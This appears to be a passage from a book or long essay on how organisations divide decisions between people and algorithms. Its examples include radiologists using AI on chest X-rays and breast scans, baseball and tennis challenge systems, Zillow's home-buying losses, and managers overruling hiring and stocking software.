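MASAI's software determined how many doctors would read a scan. Many hospitals use AI more simply, by showing a doctor its prediction and letting her decide what to do with it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. (This is not the similarly named team that divided decisions into prediction and judgement.) The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists.

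The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4 per cent longer. Their answers were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

On average, the gains and losses cancel out. The predictions helped when they confidently ruled out the condition and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confident, usually rightly, that nothing was wrong.

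Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. One is that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI advice, also found it. By itself, this mistake only loses part of the AI's benefit, because a doctor who adjusts a judgement too little in the right direction is still no worse off than before.

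The radiologists' other mistake, which can leave them worse off, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 per cent. The AI has picked up the same shadow and also reports 31 per cent, so she has learned nothing new and should not change her estimate. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 16:9, or 64 per cent.

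The radiologists in the experiment made both mistakes at once, so the first partly hid the second. On a logarithmic scale of odds, they gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. For the patient with the shadow, this gives

0.88 × ln(4/9) + 0.26 × ln(4) ≈ −0.35,

which corresponds to a probability of 41 per cent. Two readings of 31 per cent have turned into 41 per cent for no good reason. The experiment showed the same pattern. When the AI reported a probability between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although someone who combined the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

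The AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and the radiologists had little time to get used to it, so the result may not hold for every hospital. Nor did it hold for every radiologist, since 48 per cent improved. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data but counted only yes-or-no answers, on a longer list of findings. Accuracy rose from 90.09 to 90.61 per cent with AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more, perhaps because doctors who know when they are unsure can better judge when to rely on the AI.

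### Sorting the chest X-rays

If doctors combine the evidence badly, a hospital can give each case to either the doctor or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one condition, airspace opacity, at $10 a reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As the cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would share many more cases with the AI.

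Gao and colleagues tested sorting rules on part of the same data, covering 159 radiologists and 324 X-rays. They trained a program on 259 of the X-rays to choose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, then tested it on the other 65. They measured the cost of using a radiologist on the same scale as diagnostic error. At a cost of 0.02, asking a radiologist is worthwhile only if it brings the stated probability at least two percentage points closer to the right answer.

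| Cost of asking a radiologist | Airspace opacity: X-rays sent to a radiologist | Abnormal heart or central chest: X-rays sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| 0.02 | 35 of 65 | 1 of 65 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

A small penalty for using radiologists removed them almost entirely from one diagnosis, while they kept half of the cases for the other. A single rule for the whole department would not have allowed for this difference. With a penalty of 0.02, sorting scored 0.012 higher than the best single rule for airspace opacity and 0.044 higher for the other diagnosis. These gains are rough estimates because the test included only 65 X-rays.

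When radiologists were assumed to cost nothing, the best single rule was to let them see the AI's prediction every time. This does not necessarily contradict the advice to keep radiologists and the AI apart, because the two teams asked different questions. Gao and colleagues looked for one rule to apply to every X-ray, while Agarwal and colleagues chose the best option for each level of the AI's prediction and counted the harm from wrong decisions. Neither result shows whether AI helps radiologists in general.

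### Are people and AI better together?

The chest X-ray result is not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

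Which of the two was better alone made a large difference. When people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One group of researchers had run the same experiment on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
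| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right, as managers can when they overrule an algorithm. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Outperforming the better of the person or the AI working alone is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know beforehand which is better, and the law may not let it use the AI alone. MASAI did not test this, since no group in the trial had its scans read by software alone. It shows that radiologists with AI did well against two radiologists, but not whether they would have beaten the AI alone. That result is consistent with the meta-analysis, which also found that people with AI usually do better than people alone.

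In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work people would do and which the AI would do. In those, the combination did slightly better than either people or the AI alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

The experiments were all published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about recent AI models. Their design may also have made people look worse than they are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. Where people got both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to beat the better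 of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. An explanation may help only people who can find out how often the AI is right. This compares different studies, none of which varied the feedback on purpose, so something else may explain the difference.

Doctors change how they use AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it, so more agreement does not by itself mean more correct diagnoses. Patient deaths did not change even though each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, which is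 some evidence against a serious decline in care.

Radiologists find it hard to learn from feedback in breast screening. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, and may never find out if the woman goes to another hospital. Programmes that want doctors to learn when to trust the software would have to send them the results.

### Who should judge first?

The order in which the doctor and the software judge determines how much each can influence the other.

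| Protocol | What the doctor knows when she first judges | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Software first | What the software has highlighted | The doctor decides |
| Doctor first | Only the scan; she sees the AI's answer afterwards | The doctor may revise her answer |
| Software as a separate reader | Only the scan | A consensus meeting decides |

MASAI, which ran the software first, is the only one of the three protocols that cuts out a reading before any doctor has looked at the scan. But radiologists may pay less attention to the rest of the image when the software highlights a spot, and may be too reassured when it highlights nothing.

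Asking the doctor to judge the scan before she sees the software's result keeps it from influencing her initial view and leaves a record of that view. It doesn't reduce the number of readings, and it may not improve the final answer. Agarwal and colleagues used this order with 35 of their radiologists and found no sign that order affected diagnostic quality. That makes sense if the main difficulty is combining the doctor's judgement with the software's, because she still has to do that after recording her own.

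When the software is a separate reader, nobody has to combine the evidence while looking at the scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the scan went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading.

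Two readers, like two operators in a test car, are less likely to fail together if they work separately. If a doctor and the software each miss a quarter of cancers independently, they will both miss about 6 per cent of them. That rises to 25 per cent if the doctor follows the software. The real figure for separate readers would be higher than 6 per cent, because some cancers barely show on the image and are hard for anyone to find.

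But a third reader adds work. A programme could save time by replacing the second radiologist with the software, although the consensus meeting would then have to deal with the software's false alarms. Tennis officials use the machine only when a player appeals. That would not work in screening, because a woman cannot tell that her scan has been misread.

A hospital can also tell the doctor that the software has passed her a difficult case but withhold its prediction. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which this improved people's performance. This approach might suit scans that score 10, where a second reader is most useful if she forms her own opinion. MASAI compared a single AI protocol with screening without AI, so it cannot show that its order was the best.

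### Who answers for a missed cancer

Gommers said the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", according to ScienceBlog. At least one radiologist read each scan, so when a cancer is missed, a doctor can still be asked to explain her reading.

However, sorting changes what the doctor has to answer for. Under the old system, two doctors had to miss a cancer before a woman was wrongly cleared. Now one doctor clears most women alone. The screening programme, not the doctor, made that choice when it set the threshold, so the programme should answer for how many cancers fall below it and whether anyone checked the threshold after a software update. If an inquiry looked only at the doctor's reading, she would take the blame for the programme's choice and become the kind of crumple zone that Elish described.

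An inquiry also has to establish whether anyone made a mistake, because some interval cancers grow after the screening and others do not show on the scan. Swedish law compensates patients for avoidable injuries without requiring them to prove negligence, so a woman there doesn't have to wait for the doctor, hospital and software company to agree on who was careless, as she might in many other countries.

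The software's record can make the doctor look worse in hindsight. If the software highlighted a spot that she dismissed and that later proved to be cancer, her decision will be hard to defend, even if she was right to dismiss a hundred similar spots. She could protect herself by calling back every woman with a highlighted spot, but that would cause many more false alarms. MASAI found no such increase. In the chest X-ray experiment, too, radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, which they would not have done if avoiding blame had been their only aim. But the experiment used past patients' cases, so nobody could sue them, and radiologists in a clinic may become more cautious after the first lawsuit.

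### Where doctors learn

Another objection to sorting is that doctors learn from routine cases. A radiologist recognises an unusual scan partly because she has seen thousands of normal ones. If software handles the easy scans, future specialists may be less able to judge the hard ones or notice when the software is wrong.

MASAI's protocol avoids the worst of this, since radiologists still read the easy scans. But at the trial's rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year needs about 116,000 readings instead of 207,000. If a radiologist has to do 5,000 a year to stay in practice, that is enough work for 23 radiologists instead of 41. Readers also lose a colleague's opinion on most of their scans, which is one of the few quick ways to find out that they have missed something.

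Some evidence from another field suggests that skills can fade. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without it, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before they started using AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

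The objection is a reason to pay for some readings that the cost formula would reject. In the example with 1,000 scans, a trainee could be the second reader for a random tenth of the low-scoring scans. That would add 90 readings and bring the total to 1,190, still about 40 per cent fewer than if two radiologists read every scan. The trainee would see ordinary scans and compare her answers with an experienced colleague's, and the programme would gradually learn how many cancers its radiologists miss when they read alone.

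## Baseball and tennis: people make the call and a machine settles appeals

Baseball and tennis players, unlike a woman whose scan is misread, often see the mistake as it happens. Both sports have used this to divide decisions so that a person makes the first call, a player may appeal it, and a machine settles the appeal.

### Baseball's challenge system

In baseball, if the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire judges whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate. A pitch in the zone is a strike, and one that misses it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

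Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced appeals against these calls in 2026. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, a page on the league's statistics site, lists the rules. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may appeal, and he must do so immediately, without help from coaches or teammates. A camera system then shows the ball's path on the stadium screen, and its ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when an appeal fails, so a team can keep appealing as long as its appeals succeed. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning.

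Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The mid-June figures below come from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

| Who appealed | Success rate to mid-June | Success rate, full season |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 59.4% | 59% |
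| Batters | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 53.3% of 4,452 | 54% of 10,557 |

Catchers have the best view because they crouch directly behind the plate, as CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* explains. Pitchers are at least 50 feet away and often still moving. Batters sometimes appeal out of frustration, which hurts the whole team because teammates share two challenges. Newsday (2026) reported that one Yankees player said he got a $1,000 fine after a particularly bad appeal.

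### Why umpires are not wrong half the time

Players appeal only a few calls, mostly ones they believe are wrong. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, counted 143,126 called pitches in 983 games in the second half of the season. Players challenged 4,516 of them and won 2,468 of those challenges, so the machine corrected 1.7 per cent of all calls. The error rate is higher, because players let many wrong calls stand.

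| Which calls | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Calls that players challenged, 2026 | 54% |
| Calls within three inches of the zone's edge, 2026 | about 20% |
| All calls, by umpire, 2025 | 4% to 9% |

The middle figure comes from *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). The last comes from a website that grades umpires, which Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) cite in *Inside Baseball*. A company that reviews only the decisions customers complain about would make the same mistake if it treated the share of successful complaints as its staff's error rate.

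### When to appeal

A player should appeal when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues write this as

q × G > (1 − q) × L,

where q is the chance that the umpire was wrong, G is what the team gains from reversing the call and L is the value of the challenge it loses if the umpire was right. They measure both values in runs, baseball's points. G is the difference in how many runs a team would score on average in the rest of the inning. L is the number of runs the team could expect to recover from later wrong calls with the extra challenge. Rearranging the formula shows that an appeal is worthwhile when q is above L ÷ (G + L).

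They compare two batters, each with two challenges left in the first inning.

| | Starling Marte | Nathaniel Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| The call | A third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base | A strike on the first pitch, with nobody on base |
| Gain from a reversal (G) | 0.782 runs | 0.032 runs |
| Value of the challenge (L) | 0.090 runs | 0.085 runs |
| Chance of success needed | 10.3% | 72.6% |
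| What he did | Accepted the call, although the pitch was outside the zone | Appealed and won |

Under their model, a batter who judged the position of Marte's pitch exactly as the cameras did would have given himself only a 39 per cent chance of winning an appeal, because he knows his eye is imprecise. He should still appeal, because the expected gain is 0.39 × 0.782, or about 0.31 runs, and the expected loss is 0.61 × 0.090, or about 0.05. Lowe won his appeal, but the possible gain did not justify the risk unless he was very sure he was right.

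L is above zero only because challenges are limited. If players could challenge without limit or penalty, they should appeal every call they had any chance of reversing, out of about 146 called pitches a game. The limit makes them save their appeals for calls that are very important or very clearly wrong. In the first inning, a home batter who stands to gain 0.10 runs should challenge only if his chance of success is at least 47 per cent with two challenges left, or 61 per cent with one. A challenge is worth less late in the game because fewer calls remain.

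Players' appeals mostly fit the formula. They won 61 per cent of their appeals in the first three innings but only 40 per cent in the ninth, when there was little reason to save one. In Baseball Reference's figures, they won 59 per cent of appeals on the first pitch to a batter, when little depended on the call, but 38 per cent with three balls and two strikes, when the next call decides the batter's turn. KSL reported that Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

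The limit on appeals also leaves many clear mistakes uncorrected. Lee and colleagues found that when umpires miscalled pitches one to three inches from the edge of the strike zone, batters appealed about 19 to 30 per cent of the time and the fielding side 31 to 65 per cent. According to Baseball Savant, catchers gained on average 40 per cent of the runs that appeals could have won them.

Teams might recover more runs by appealing more often, even if they won a smaller share of their appeals. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found that their formula would have recovered 18.5 per cent more runs than the players did over the 983 games, while winning 44 per cent of its appeals instead of 55. The gain is small, at 0.084 runs a game for both teams together, and it assumes that players can follow the formula in the second or so they have to decide. But it shows why a high success rate can be a sign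 of too much caution. Appeals did rise during the season, from 3.76 a game in March to 4.61 in September. Teams appealed even more often in the playoffs, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

### How review changes the first call

An official who knows a machine can overrule him may change how he makes every call, including those nobody appeals. Tennis is a good sport for measuring this because the Hawk-Eye camera system was recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could appeal to it.

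Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used these records for 698 men's singles matches between 2005 and 2008. Players could appeal to Hawk-Eye in 589 of the matches but not in the other 109. The researchers worked out the officials' original calls from the course of each point and the records of appeals, and checked their method against match videos. They treated Hawk-Eye's reading as correct because its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm. They compared calls on balls that landed at similar distances from the line, adjusting for speed, score and type of match.

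Officials called more close balls "in" when calls could be reviewed. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was about 25 per cent without review and 8.6 percentage points higher with it. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. The difference between these two changes is statistically significant, but it shrinks by almost a third and loses significance when the comparison covers only tournaments that appear in both periods. The shift is therefore likely but not certain.

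The probable reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder to correct than a wrong "in" call. If an official wrongly calls a ball in, Hawk-Eye's reversal normally decides the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or have it replayed. One of the players may well object. Officials avoid that argument by calling a doubtful ball in.

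Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, they tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake, especially after a wrong "out" call. They may also have learned from the replays that they had been calling too many close balls out. The study can't separate these causes, although a senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

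Having a machine to correct them did not make officials careless. Their overall error rate on balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls at first | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistaken "out" calls at first | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes left after appeals | 13.9 | 9.0 |

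Someone deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might have assumed that officials would keep making the same calls. That buyer would have expected 10.2 mistakes to remain after appeals, and so would have undervalued the system. But if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the buyer would have overvalued it. An organisation therefore needs to know how many mistakes its staff will make, and of which kinds, once a machine reviews their decisions.

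Lee and colleagues found that baseball umpires also changed their calls. In 2026 the zone they called moved closer to the machine's than expected from the trend since 2015, and they called far fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, for every type of pitch. After an appeal reversed a call, the umpire adjusted later calls at the same edge of the zone, but the effect had faded by the umpire's next game. MLB also introduced a new definition of the zone that year, so appeals may not explain the whole change.

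### Should the machine make every call?

MLB tested full automation in lower leagues from 2019 and decided against it. Wang and colleagues report that in the league's 2024 survey of players and coaches, 8 per cent wanted the machine to make every call, 54 per cent preferred appeals and 38 per cent preferred umpires alone. Fans also preferred appeals. One reason is that catchers are valued for catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, a skill that would be useless if a camera made every call. In July 2026 the league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, said that MLB was "letting the dust settle" before going further.

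MLB also found that the rulebook did not describe the zone umpires used. The rulebook defines the zone as a three-dimensional space whose height depends on the batter's stance. When the machine applied a three-dimensional zone, it called strikes on curveballs that clipped the space but that umpires had always called balls. MLB spent years deciding what the standard should be, and chose a flat zone above the middle of the plate, from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height.

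The case for full automation is that appeals leave most mistakes uncorrected. In the tennis data, they corrected 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls and 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. In baseball, they recovered about a third of the runs at stake in wrong calls. The cameras track every ball, so the league could correct wrong calls that it now lets stand. Appeals also reward teams for their skill at appealing, which some fans enjoy, but that skill has little to do with where the ball went.

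South Korea's baseball league has used a machine to call every pitch since 2024, but the calls still depend on small details in how a strike is defined. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) tried to reconstruct the system's rule from its calls. A rule that counts a strike when any part of the ball touches the zone matched 98.6 per cent of them, while one that requires the whole ball to be inside matched 93 per cent. Switching from one rule to the other would therefore change at least one call in 18.

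Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with electronic calling in 2025. On 6 July, in a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, the system's operators mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court for one game, and nobody told the chair umpire. The system missed three calls, and the umpire made two of them himself. The third came on Pavlyuchenkova's game point, when Kartal hit the ball long and no call was made. The umpire stopped play and ordered a replay of the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match. The All England Club apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking during a match.

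The umpire was allowed to call the ball out himself. But like Uber's operator, he suddenly had to take over a task the machine normally did, and he didn't know the machine had stopped. A line judge would have been watching that line.

This is a good argument for a warning light in the umpire's chair, but a weaker one for bringing back line judges. In the tennis study, an average match still had about two wrong calls even with officials and appeals, which is not much better than Wimbledon's faulty game. The more serious danger is that an automated fault affects every ball until somebody notices it, whereas a line judge who misses one ball will probably get the next one right.

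### Appeals in an organisation

Limited appeals can work inside a company when the same people appeal repeatedly. Suppose sales teams can ask an expert at head office to re-check discounts the finance department has refused. If each team can lose only two appeals a quarter, it will save its appeals for large customers or obvious mistakes, and the expert will have time to examine each one properly.

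The limit on appeals makes little sense for a customer who has had one refund refused, because she has no later appeal to lose. A citizen's right to contest an official decision also should not depend on having an appeal left.

A company should also check who can appeal. Customers appeal refusals but not refunds they should not have received. If reversals count against a clerk, he can avoid them by approving doubtful claims, much as tennis officials avoided the more awkward reversal. Re-checking a random sample of approvals would reduce that temptation.

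Other organisations would find the speed and accuracy of the machine's answer hardest to copy. A tennis player may dislike Hawk-Eye's ruling, but within seconds everyone can see where the ball landed, to within a few millimetres. A retailer learns only weeks later whether it ordered too many coats, and an employer usually doesn't ever learn how a rejected applicant would have done. If a machine overturns a manager's decision in cases like these, it replaces one uncertain judgement with another, and the manager may have good reason to keep arguing.

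## House prices, stock orders and hiring: when managers may overrule the algorithm

A company that buys houses to resell them learns only months later whether it paid too much. By then it may have bought thousands more at prices set by the same software, as happened to Zillow, an American property website, in 2021. Letting staff overrule the software would not necessarily have helped, because in field studies of retailers and employers, managers who overruled software often made the results worse. Whether a company should allow it depends largely on what its managers know that is missing from the software's data.

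### Zillow's losses

Zillow Offers bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. Software estimated what each house would sell for, and Zillow based its offer on that estimate. From February 2021, it used the estimate on its website as the opening offer for some houses.

On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet bought. Zillow had presumably already agreed to buy most of these, since it had stopped signing new contracts in October, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Rich Barton,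 the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down therefore came to about $31,400 per house bought, or 8 per cent of that quarter's average sale price of about $387,000.

Zillow did not mention any limits on its staff in its announcement, but The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that the company had pushed to buy houses faster that year and had restricted its pricing staff from changing the software's offers. If so, the staff lost the right to change offers just as the company was buying more houses than ever. But this does not show that they would have prevented the losses had they kept it.

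### What the staff could have corrected

If the software is typically wrong by $30,000 on each house, and its errors on different houses are unrelated, they mostly cancel out over 9,680 houses, leaving a total error of typically about $3 million (30,000 × √9,680). If the software instead overestimates every house by $30,000, the total is $290 million. Zillow's fourth-quarter forecast suggests that many of its errors were shared across houses, since the company expected to lose money on a group of houses it had not yet bought.

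Several things could have caused a shared error. House prices had risen unusually fast in the first half of 2021 and then slowed, and software trained on past sales had few examples of such a market. Owners also choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the software is right on average. If 60 per cent of owners accept the high offers and 20 per cent accept the low ones, the company overpays for three-quarters of the houses it buys, and its average purchase is $10,000 too expensive.

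Zillow also had too few people to renovate and resell its houses, which it blamed for its October pause and for selling fewer houses than planned. A backlog ties up money and makes forecasting harder, because the software has to predict prices further ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* lists the need for capital alongside the forecasting problem, which may help explain why Zillow closed the business instead of shrinking it. Opendoor, a larger rival, kept buying houses in the same market, so the market alone probably did not force Zillow out. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion the following year, when the market cooled.

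Each of these problems calls for a different decision right.

| Problem | Who might notice it | What they need the right to do |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a fault in one house | Someone who has visited it | Change that offer |
| Owners mostly accept offers that are too high | Someone who compares accepted and refused offers | Lower all offers |
| Prices stop rising across the market | Someone who follows the latest sales | Pause purchases |
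| Repairs take too long | The manager in charge of renovation | Limit the number of purchases |

The press reports were about the right to change single offers, which would have helped mainly with faults in individual houses. A pricing analyst who lowers one offer because the cellar is damp does not correct the other 9,679. To contain market-wide errors, the company would need a limit like those in trading, such as a rule that purchases stop if resale prices fall 3 per cent below forecast for two weeks. Because resales come late, it would also need an earlier signal, such as a sudden rise in the share of owners who accept its offers.

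Dixon's adjustable weight would reduce the software's influence more gradually. In that model, the AI's reported confidence is only one input, separate from its record on past forecasts. This matters in a market like that of 2021, because software can report high confidence in conditions that are new to it. For houses, the older procedure that the model falls back on might be valuation by local valuers. They would be slower, so the company would have to buy fewer houses.

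### When managers overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm rated 48 per cent of them green (the best rating), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

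The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25 per cent longer. The gain is valuable to employers whose typical worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the test. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum would be ten, if the manager hired two yellows ahead of all five greens, so the exception rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. The average rate across the study was 22 per cent.

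Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6 per cent shorter. The test lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

There are innocent explanations for some exceptions. The data do not include job offers, so a manager may have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers might also have made exceptions to hire faster workers, even if those workers would leave the job sooner. At the six firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who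 made more exceptions hired noticeably faster workers.

The most direct comparison is between applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later, and those chosen ahead of them. Compared with the reds chosen ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows chosen ahead of them was only 4 per cent, which could be chance.

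Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. Even a manager with useful knowledge can do worse on average if she makes enough exceptions for favourites or on wrong guesses. The researchers compared managers who chose how often to overrule the test, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment. They also warn that private knowledge may be worth more in skilled jobs. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

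### Two experiments with car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a retailer of car parts. Software recommended which parts to stock, and the retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could overrule it. On average, their changes reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The changes increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. This may be because the software had years of sales figures for older parts but hardly any for new ones.

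The same two researchers and a third colleague later got the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a car parts chain change the sales forecast that the software used to calculate how much to stock. Profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than when the software worked alone.

The experiments were not designed to be compared, so they cannot show why their results differ. One likely reason is that people stepped in at different points. When merchants correct a forecast, they add a fact about demand that the software lacked, and the software still weighs the cost of storage against the cost of lost sales. If they change the final decision instead, they also have to weigh those costs themselves, and may do it worse than the software.

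In the second experiment, too, people helped most with growing products. On the researchers' scale, the forecast error for these fell from 5.98 without merchants to 2.35 with them. For established products it barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. The top-earning tenth of products accounted for about two-thirds of the total financial benefit, while the merchants' changes reduced profits in three of the four lowest-earning tenths. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 per cent of established products, regardless of how much those products earned. The chain could have gained most of the benefit with far fewer changes.

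### A hundred overrides

An override can contain private knowledge, meaning something the manager knows and the software doesn't, or it can be noise. Kesavan and colleagues give a formula for separating the two, which can be written as

change in average squared error = average of (override²) + 2 × average of (software's error × override).

The software's error is its forecast minus the true figure, and the override is the amount the manager adds or takes away. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of 20 units counts four times as much as an error of 10. The first term always adds to the squared error, because any change to a forecast can miss. The second term is negative, and so reduces the squared error, when managers tend to adjust forecasts in the opposite direction to the software's errors.

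Suppose a manager overrides the forecasts for 100 products. Half the forecasts are 10 units too high and half are 10 units too low, and she changes each by 10. A change in the right direction removes the error, and one in the wrong direction doubles it to 20. For 30 products she knows something useful, such as that a rival shop is closing, and changes the forecast in the right direction. She guesses for the other 70, and changes 35 in the right direction and 35 in the wrong one.

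| What the firm allows | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| No overrides | 10,000 |
| All 100 overrides | 14,000 |
| All 100, but at half the size | 9,500 |
| Only the 30 based on knowledge | 7,000 |

She moved 65 of the 100 forecasts in the right direction but still made the total error 40 per cent larger. By the formula, her changes added an average of 100 to the error for each product and removed an average of 2 × 30 = 60, a net increase of 40. With full-size changes, she would need to know something about at least half of the products to avoid increasing the total error. In the car parts experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 and removed about 4,130, so their knowledge clearly outweighed their noise.

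Whether the overrides help depends on how much large errors cost. If being wrong by 20 units were only twice as bad as being wrong by 10, the 100 overrides together would reduce the total error from 1,000 to 700. A firm therefore has to know what its errors cost, and not just how often its managers were right, before it can judge them.

The best row in the table suggests that a manager may overrule the software if she can name a fact missing from its data and records that fact before anyone knows the result. She could cite a strike at the supplier's factory, for example, but not just her belief that a product will sell. The firm keeps the software's original recommendation, compares it with the manager's decision when the results come in, and sorts the comparisons by type of reason. If overrides based on reports of strikes keep improving the orders, the firm can add those reports to the software's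 data.

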